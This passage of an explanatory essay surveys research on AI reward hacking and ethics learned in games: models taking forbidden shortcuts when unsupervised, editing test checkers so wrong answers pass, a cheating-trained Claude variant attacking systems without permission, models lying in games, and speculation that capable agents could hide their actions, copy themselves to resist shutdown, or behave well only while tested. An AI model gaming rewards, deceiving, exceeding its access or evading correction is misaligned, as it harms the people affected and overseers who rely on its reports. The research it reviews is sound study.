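| Absent supervisor | Reaching a goal, with a penalty for taking a forbidden short cut when a supervisor is present | The same penalty whether or not a supervisor is present |
| Tomato watering | Tomatoes that look watered, although one square on the grid makes them all look watered | Tomatoes that really are watered |
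| Boat race | Crossing arrows on the track | Progress around the track |

Leike and colleagues tested two of the leading reinforcement-learning methods of the time. Both learned to earn a high visible reward but did badly on the hidden measure in tasks where reward and measure differed. The team had expected this because neither method had a way to handle the difference. A program can't obey a rule that affects neither its rewards nor anything it can see. The result shows that getting better at earning a reward won't make up for what the reward leaves out, and it isn't a criticism of those two methods in particular.

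### Language models on the same grids

Language models might be expected to do better, because they have read a great deal about supervisors, tomatoes and boat races. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four of them the grids as text, with a list of possible actions but no explanation of the aim or the rewards. These are the average scores over 100 attempts, with the visible reward first and the hidden one second:

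| Model | Absent supervisor | Tomato watering | Boat race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 / 0.4 | 10.7 / 3.6 | −19.0 / −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 / 13.4 | 13.3 / 3.4 | 9.4 / 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 / 5.4 | 5.0 / 5.0 | −19.9 / −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 / 12.3 | 7.8 / 3.8 | 24.1 / 48.4 |

All four models preferred the forbidden shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single arrow. Çağatan and Zhao call this reward hacking, but Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a much higher visible reward by completing laps. GPT-5-mini did poorly on both the visible reward and the intended goal, so its loop isn't a clear case of specification gaming.

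The missing instructions also make the scores harder to interpret, since a person who didn't know the aim might take the shortcut too. Çağatan and Zhao checked this in the boat race by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still less than half what Qwen3-235B-Thinking had scored without being told. A good hidden score can also be misleading. In a task that tests whether a model avoids being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well because it mistook the square that interrupts it for an item to collect.

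Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. The visible scores rose, but the hidden scores did not improve and sometimes fell. The models were skilled enough at the start to find behaviour that earned reward, and they settled on it before trying anything safer. Larger models were no better at avoiding this, and neither prompts to explore nor rewards for varied behaviour solved the problem.

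These models are small by 2026 standards and the grids are tiny, so we can't infer from the scores how often commercial agents game their rewards. Çağatan and Zhao point out that most of the known cases in leading models were discovered only afterwards, and that outsiders can't retrain those models to study the cause. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) builds the same kinds of conflict into office tasks that are closer to real use, such as migrating a database or reviewing compliance. The next section discusses whether training that rewards such behaviour also affects a model's conduct elsewhere.

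### "Reward is enough"

David Silver, who helped develop AlphaZero, and three other DeepMind researchers draw a much more hopeful lesson from games. In *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), they propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as ways of maximising reward in some environment. Go researchers once studied openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, but AlphaZero learned them all from a single reward for winning. The researchers argue that richer environments would demand richer abilities, perhaps eventually all the abilities associated with intelligence.

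"Reward is enough", a 2021 paper, suggests that the choice of reward may hardly matter for whether intelligence emerges. Its example is an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, invent new tools and build a corporation.

The example also shows that the hypothesis has little to do with intended goals. An agent that runs a pebble corporation is very capable, but few people would want one. If Silver and colleagues are right, almost any reward could produce great ability, even a badly chosen one, and the CoastRunners boat would only get better at circling.

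TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the claim is "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and that Silver and colleagues repeat it without offering specific evidence. This is a fair criticism of the claim as an explanation, because one can describe almost any ability after the fact as serving some reward. But Silver and colleagues also conjecture that an agent learning by trial and error would acquire these abilities in practice, and researchers can test that.

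Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, dispute the assumption that a single number is an adequate reward. Silver and colleagues had argued that one number can represent a weighted combination of several aims. It can, but someone has to choose the weights, and if they are fixed, a large enough gain in one aim can make up for any loss in another. A reward that adds up profit and safety would favour an unsafe factory if it were profitable enough.

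### Rewards guided by users

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) deals more directly with the choice of reward. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that programs like AlphaZero never moved from simulations with exact rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. Language models handle a far wider range of tasks, but Silver and Sutton think learning from human data can't take them far beyond what people already know. They want agents to learn mainly from their own experience over months or years.

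Silver and Sutton propose rewards based on measured consequences, which they call *grounded* rewards. At present, a person often rates a model's answer before anyone has tried it, so the model can't discover a strategy that the rater fails to appreciate. For a cake recipe, Silver and Sutton would prefer a rating from someone who has eaten the cake to one from an expert who has only read the recipe.

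They sketch one way to steer such an agent:

1. A user states a broad goal, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network chooses relevant measurements, such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and combines them into one reward.
3. The agent learns to maximise that reward.
4. The user reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network in step 2.

A little human feedback could then guide a great deal of independent learning. On a DeepMind podcast, Silver said this feedback might also make agents safer. For example, a system that had begun to make too many paperclips would detect people's distress and change course. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained. He has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which has reportedly raised about a billion dollars, according to *Era of Experience* (2026),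 a post on a personal website.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to give reinforcement-learning agents safe goals, replied in April 2025 with *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful AI will probably learn in roughly this way, but expects that the plan for steering it will fail.

Byrnes begins with specification gaming. If the reward depends on the steps a fitness tracker records, an agent could earn more by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. If it depends on a Spanish exam score, the agent could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to pressure the user into reporting satisfaction. Silver and Sutton's adjustable network would choose among many such rewards, but Byrnes thinks this doesn't help, because a sufficiently capable agent would find a harmful way to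 maximise any of them.

*Foom & Doom 2* (2025), also by Byrnes, adds that reward functions are written in code, not natural language. The network in Silver and Sutton's plan partly addresses this, since it could take in what the user writes. But a learned reward can be wrong too, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) found with a version of the tomato task. One method learned its reward from comparisons between pairs of attempts, of the kind people give. In the first 1,800 comparisons, visiting more tomatoes was always better, so the method learned to reward every visit to a tomato, although only the first visit waters it. The program then stayed at one tomato. Further comparisons improved its behaviour for a while and then made it worse. This is a very small test, but the error is much like the one in CoastRunners.

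Byrnes grants that developers can usually fix such failures today. They train an agent, see what it does, and if they don't like it, switch it off and change the reward. OpenAI could do this with its boat. He expects the method to stop working once an agent plans well enough to treat being switched off as an obstacle, because it could then hide what it is doing or copy itself elsewhere. Goal misgeneralisation adds to the danger because an agent chooses plans by their estimated value. If it wrongly values a plan to alter its own reward, it may be too late to correct the error afterwards.

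Byrnes also thinks that experience with people and chatbots gives us false confidence. Most people have innate social drives that make kindness rewarding in itself, and language models pick up much of their behaviour from human writing. An agent that learned almost entirely from its own rewards would have neither. It could learn what people feel without caring about it, unless its designers found a reward that made it care. Byrnes says nobody knows how to write such a reward.

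Sutton replied on X, and Byrnes answered him there. In an earlier talk, Sutton had asked why people already fear AIs that don't exist, and whether the threat comes from the machines or from our own suspicion of the unfamiliar. Byrnes objects that *Welcome to the Era of Experience* itself predicts future agents' abilities from their algorithms, and that one can reason about their motives in the same way.

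A reader suggested in the comments that developers may have to solve specification gaming anyway before they can build extremely capable systems. Byrnes expected ordinary corrections to keep working for language models, and thought AI companies would soon fix the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3. Another commenter expected such fixes to work in every case developers test but to fail in more extreme ones.

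Byrnes's examples of agents gaming a reward are convincing, since much weaker programs have already done similar things. His prediction that correction will eventually fail is less certain, because it concerns agents nobody has built. Silver and Sutton's plan depends on people noticing a bad reward and changing it in time, but their paper does not explain how to ensure that a very capable agent would let them.

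## Ethical conduct in games and what carries over

Researchers can label the harmful actions in a game and train a program to avoid them. This is easier than making an agent care about people, a problem Byrnes considers unsolved. The trained program may or may not behave any better outside the game.

### Scoring harm in text adventures

MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues published in 2023, is a set of 134 text adventures with more than 572,000 scenes. The player reads a scene and picks an action from a list. The games award points for reaching goals, and each action also carries labels for the harm it does. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, describe the three scales:

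- *Power* adds up the player's physical energy, money, social influence and influence on other characters' well-being over a whole game.
- *Violations* counts actions that break a moral rule. There are 13 kinds, including deception, stealing and killing.
- *Disutility* counts the scenes in which the player makes other characters worse off.

One choice can count on all three scales. For example, a player who robs a merchant gains money, commits a theft and leaves the merchant worse off. Choosing actions at random scores 100 on each scale, so a score of 150 means 50% more than random play.

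Mujtaba and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning program separately on each of ten games, with points as its only reward. They compared it with a small, 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 2, which had not practiced the games.

| Player | Share of available points | Power | Violations | Disutility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points | 29.7% | 164 | 162 | 177 |
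| Trained on points with an "artificial conscience" | 27.7% | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Llama 2 | 12.8% | 101 | 104 | 98 |
| Llama 2, told to behave ethically | 12.4% | 99 | 97 | 101 |

Training on points alone clearly made the program more harmful than choosing actions at random. The program never received the labels for harm, and robbing or deceiving someone is often a good way to reach a goal in these stories, so the result doesn't mean that it learned to value harm.

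Llama 2's scores are close to those of random choice in every column, including points. A player that can hardly pursue a goal is unlikely to hurt anyone in pursuit of it, so the model's seemingly much better behavior is almost no evidence about its ethics. Pan and colleagues had used GPT-4, a much stronger model, for their own language-model players.

### What steering achieved

The artificial conscience is a second network trained to recognise harmful actions. While the program trains, this network lowers the program's estimate of an action's value if the action's harm score is high enough. Without the conscience, the program scored more points than random play but also committed more violations. The conscience removed about nine-tenths of those extra violations and kept about nine-tenths of the extra points.

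Mujtaba and colleagues wanted a method that works on a finished program without retraining it. They trained classifiers to recognise each kind of harm and mixed their preferences with the program's own:

new probability = (1 − α) × program's probability + α × classifier's probability

If the program would kill a guard 80% of the time and the classifier would do so 10% of the time, an α of 0.5 averages the two to 45%. At that setting, average violations fell from 162 to 100, slightly lower than with the conscience. But the program collected only 15.6% of the available points, losing about four-fifths of the improvement over random play that it had gained from training. Mujtaba and colleagues correctly say that their method outperforms training with a conscience on ethical behaviour, but training with a conscience loses far fewer points.

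The new method is better for controlling one kind of harm at a time. Steering against deception with α = 0.5 cut it from 142 to 79, while the conscience cut it only to 98. But reducing one harm can increase others. Across the games, programs that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the stories often offer a lie as the alternative to violence. A designer therefore has to decide which harms are worse.

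The team also reversed the classifiers to steer the program with a conscience towards harmful behaviour, and its deception, killing and intended harm rose almost to the levels of the program trained on points alone.

### Newer language models in moral dilemmas

More recent studies have put language models in games where acting ethically lowers their payoff. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) uses repeated games in which the most profitable action is unethical, such as breaking a contract. The models often chose that action even though the instructions made the moral stakes explicit, and more capable models were not generally more ethical.

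*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a game in which models announce their next move and then act. 44% of their announcements were false when they had no permission to lie, and 65% were false when they did. Most of the increase came from models that named one target and attacked another. These figures probably overstate lying, because they include every model that announced an attack and then held back. A model that changed its mind would also look the same as one that had planned to deceive. The rise from 44% to 65% is better evidence of deception, since permission to lie shouldn't affect how often models change their minds.

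### Moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, tried to teach a model better conduct by changing its reward. They used the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. In each round, a player earns one more point by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

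They trained Gemma 2, a small Google model with 2 billion parameters, with four different rewards:

- the points from the game
- a penalty of 3 for defecting against a player who cooperated in the previous round, and no points
- the two players' points added together
- the model's own points, minus the penalty

The last of these is the easiest way to see what the penalty does. Suppose Anna is the model and Ben is her opponent.

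| Ben's previous move | Ben's move now | Anna's reward for cooperating | Anna's reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperates | 3 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Cooperated | Defects | 0 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Defected | Cooperates | 3 | 4 |
| Defected | Defects | 0 | 1 |

If Ben cooperated last time, Anna scores 2 more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever he does next. If he defected, she scores 1 more by defecting. Her best reply in each round is therefore to copy Ben's last move, a strategy called *tit-for-tat*. Any penalty above 1 would have had this effect, because a defector never gains more than 1 in a round.

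The results roughly matched this arithmetic. With points alone, the model learned to defect nearly every time. With the penalty alone, it almost never defected against a cooperator, and with the shared total it learned to cooperate. With points and the penalty together, it cooperated and defected about equally often but avoided betraying a cooperator. All four versions trained on the same prompt, an instruction to score as many points as possible, so the models with purely moral rewards learned to act against it.

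Some models were trained on game points for the first half of training and on a moral reward for the second half. They partly stopped defecting during training, and afterwards they played much like models trained only on the moral reward.

The game was the same each time, so the moral content came from the reward, and the prisoner's dilemma gave the model practice at applying it. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) also separates the moral content from the game, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its training examples come from a two-player dilemma, and a formula for either a selfish or a moral player determines the correct choice in each.

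### How far the lesson travelled

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four new games with the same layout but different points and new names for the two actions. The model trained with the penalty still almost never defected against a cooperator.

The model trained on the shared total did less well. In one of the new games, both players get 4 if they both defect and only 1 if they both cooperate, so a player who wants the highest total should defect, but the model kept cooperating. In training, cooperating and raising the total had always earned the same reward, so the model could learn the simpler rule of always cooperating, much as the CoinRun program learned to run right.

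Other tests suggest that the models had partly learned which label to pick. During training, "action1" meant cooperate and "action2" meant defect. When the team swapped these meanings, the selfish model appeared very moral and the moral ones appeared worse, because each kept choosing its usual label. Reversing the rows and columns of the points table had a similar effect, even with new labels.

The models' training carried over only weakly to games that were not presented as tables of points. In one test, cooperating meant "clean the house with your flatmate" and defecting meant waiting for the flatmate to clean alone. The models' choices came closer to random, although each still leaned the way it had been trained. *MoralReason* (2025) similarly criticises the new games as too much like the training game to prove that what the models learned generalises.

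Selfish behaviour carried over about as well as moral behaviour did. When prompts mentioned a game and the other player's last move but gave no points, the model trained on points defected against cooperators more often than chance. That may again be a preference for one of the two labels. If it isn't, a developer who trains a model on ordinary competitive games could unintentionally teach it to exploit people who cooperate.

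### Cooperation without moral rewards

Some researchers hope that agents will learn to cooperate simply by living among other agents. The prisoner's dilemma gives this hope some mathematical support. Suppose Ben plays tit-for-tat and, after every round, there is a probability *p* that the game continues. If Anna always cooperates, she can expect

3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3 / (1 − p)

If she always defects, she gets 4 once and 1 in every later round:

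4 + p + p² + … = 4 + p / (1 − p)

When *p* is one half, cooperating is worth 6 points and defecting 5. Even without a moral reward, cooperating scores higher than defecting whenever *p* is more than one third. Gemma 2 also faced a tit-for-tat opponent, and over five rounds it could have earned 15 points by cooperating, compared with 8 by defecting. It learned to defect anyway, probably because the reward for each answer was only that round's points. The moral rewards may therefore have worked partly by correcting this focus on the current round.

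But this sort of cooperation depends on Ben's ability to retaliate. If he cooperates no matter what Anna does, she can earn 4 a round by exploiting him. An agent that learned to cooperate only because it benefited from doing so would have no reason to be kind to someone who couldn't retaliate.

DeepMind's Melting Pot is a set of games for studying such behaviour in groups. According to *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), it has about 85 test scenarios, and success seems to require understanding trust, generosity and forgiveness, but also stubbornness and deception. The agents first train together in a game, and researchers then put some of them in the same game with unfamiliar partners, who may behave quite differently. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) argues that this step is essential because agents can become so used to their training partners that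 their skills easily fail with anyone else. DORA had this problem in Diplomacy.

People who use Melting Pot don't always test for this. *CoDreamer* (2024) reports good results on four of its games, including one about cooking together, but tests the agents only in the games they trained on. It also gives all the agents the same reward, the sum of what each earned, like the shared total in Tennant's experiment. Under that reward, exploiting a partner in the prisoner's dilemma earns 4 and mutual cooperation earns 6, so the agents have no selfish reason to exploit each other. Their success shows that they can coordinate, but not that cooperation emerges when their interests conflict.

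### Raising agents in a closed simulation

Jacob Cannell proposes a much more ambitious use of simulated worlds in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*. He wants to build artificial general intelligence with an improved version of the mechanisms that produce empathy, altruism and love in people. "LOVE" stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", and a "simbox" is a simulation that the agents can't leave. Developers would test how safely agents behave inside the simulation and keep improving the designs that do well.

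Games are attractive for testing ethical conduct because mistakes would hurt nobody outside the game, and developers could stage situations that would be far too dangerous in reality. The most revealing test might be to let an agent take over its world and see how it treats the others once none of them can retaliate. Cooperation that rests on tit-for-tat should fail at that point, while real concern for others should still show.

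According to *Blog post review* (2022), the plan may have important implications for AI safety. It also faces serious objections. Good conduct in a simulated world means little unless the world is realistic, but realism gives an intelligent agent more clues that it is in a simulation, and perhaps more ways to get out. An agent that suspects it is being tested has a reason to behave well until the test is over. Simulating a complex enough society might also take more computing power than anyone would pay for.

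Even if all that worked, developers would still have to solve Byrnes's problem. Cannell expects the agents' kindness to come from mechanisms that developers design rather than from the simulation itself. The simulation would show whether they had succeeded and let them try out wrong answers more safely.

### When cheating spreads

There is better evidence that bad conduct carries over from training, but most of it comes from *reward hacking* rather than games. Reward hacking is the usual name for specification gaming in language models. For example, a model that has to write a program might tamper with the tests so that they pass.

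*School of Reward Hacks*, a 2025 paper, reported that training models to cheat at harmless tasks, such as writing poems or simple code, could make them misbehave in other ways. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on coding tasks like those it uses for its products. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, these models also misbehaved in tests unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread of misbehavior *emergent misalignment*.

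Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four openly available models. In one version, they described three ways to cheat in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. In another, they first trained the models on about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts describing the cheats. All four models learned to cheat in the first version, and two did in the second.

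The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. One small model misbehaved in 12.8% of cases on average across the tests, mostly because it did so 65% of the time in a test of whether it would frame a colleague. When the team repeated that model's training with a different random starting point, the figure for framing fell to 39%. A control model trained the same way with the cheats disabled also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour, which makes the effect of cheating harder to isolate. A larger model showed a clearer increase over its control, but to an average of only about 6%. For two of the models, the invented documents increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning.

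Experiments show that training a model to cheat on some tasks can make it cheat more on others. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes 8,993 tasks that vary in how much harm a cheat would do. After training on cheats that did minor harm, models cheated much more on the tasks where cheating would do serious harm. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* reports a similar effect in several other experiments. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, calls reward hacking "highly generalizable", but the evidence is stronger for the spread of cheating than for the spread of malice in general.

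*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a 2026 follow-up to Anthropic's study, connects this with real incidents. The researchers trained a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus to cheat, called it Hacker-Opus, and put it in simulations of recent cases in which AI agents had attacked computer systems without permission. Hacker-Opus made unauthorised attacks in every simulation, including one on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to its task. The same model without the training in cheating never made an unauthorised attack. The researchers tentatively conclude that rewarding cheating in training may have contributed to the real incidents.

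Ordinary safety tests barely distinguished Hacker-Opus from a well-behaved model. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks also gave no warning of the misconduct behind its own incidents. This is a problem for Cannell's plan too, because it relies on developers being able to recognise a badly behaved agent from its conduct in tests.

None of these studies on cheating trained its models by having them play against an opponent. *Countdown-Code* (2026) comes closest. It uses the arithmetic puzzle from the television show *Countdown*, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For instance, a player can make 25 from 2, 3 and 5 as (2 + 3) × 5. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file checks it. A model that alters the second file can pass with a wrong answer, which the researchers can easily detect because they check the arithmetic separately. The rules of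 the puzzle have no loophole. The model can cheat only because it can edit the program that checks its answer, which is impossible in a properly run game of chess.

### Does learning to bluff make a model lie?

No published study appears to have tested directly whether training a model to bluff in a game makes it lie elsewhere. Researchers have mostly studied whether models bluff well.

*Multi-agent KTO* (2025), which trained a model to play Werewolf, says that bluffing in a game is "fundamentally different from real-world deception". It adds that developers should make sure such abilities stay within games, which implies that they might not stay there on their own. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Yu and Li (2026) found that rewarding only wins and losses did not reliably teach models to play games with hidden roles, because the final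 result was too rare and noisy a signal. Rewards for reading other players correctly and for influencing them worked better, and people rated the resulting models as more persuasive. If developers reward influence over others directly, it matters more whether models also learn to seek it outside games.

There is reason to think that deception learned in games might carry over outside them. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that agents optimised only to win drifted towards deception, and that deception carried over between competitive settings better than honest strategies did. But a model could deceive in every contest and still answer a user's question truthfully. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) cites a study in which making just 1% of the training examples misaligned reduced honest behaviour by more than 20%, though those examples were not games.

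Cheating on a test breaks a rule, while a poker player who bluffs is following the rules and doing what the opponent expects. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* describes a theory that a language model maintains something like a character, which narrow training on bad conduct can shift. If that is right, training on bluffing should shift the character less than training on cheating, because honest people play poker too. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* doubts that even cheating makes a model dishonest in general. It observes that models caught cheating tend to act embarrassed and then do it again, whereas a person would usually cover it up or become defensive.

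A first experiment could use Kuhn's three-card poker, which is inexpensive to run and in which good players bluff when the bet is one unit but not when it is two. Researchers could train one copy of a model on each version, then ask both copies questions outside the game where a false answer would benefit them. The copies would have trained with the same cards and almost the same rules, so a difference in honesty would probably come from the bluffing. *SPIRAL* already trained a model on this game, but tested it on mathematics and reasoning.

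Unlike poker players, who bluff by betting, the werewolves in the game Werewolf have to make false statements. A model could stay honest after the poker experiment and still learn to lie from Werewolf. Researchers could test this by comparing a copy of the model that had played only villagers with one that had played only werewolves.
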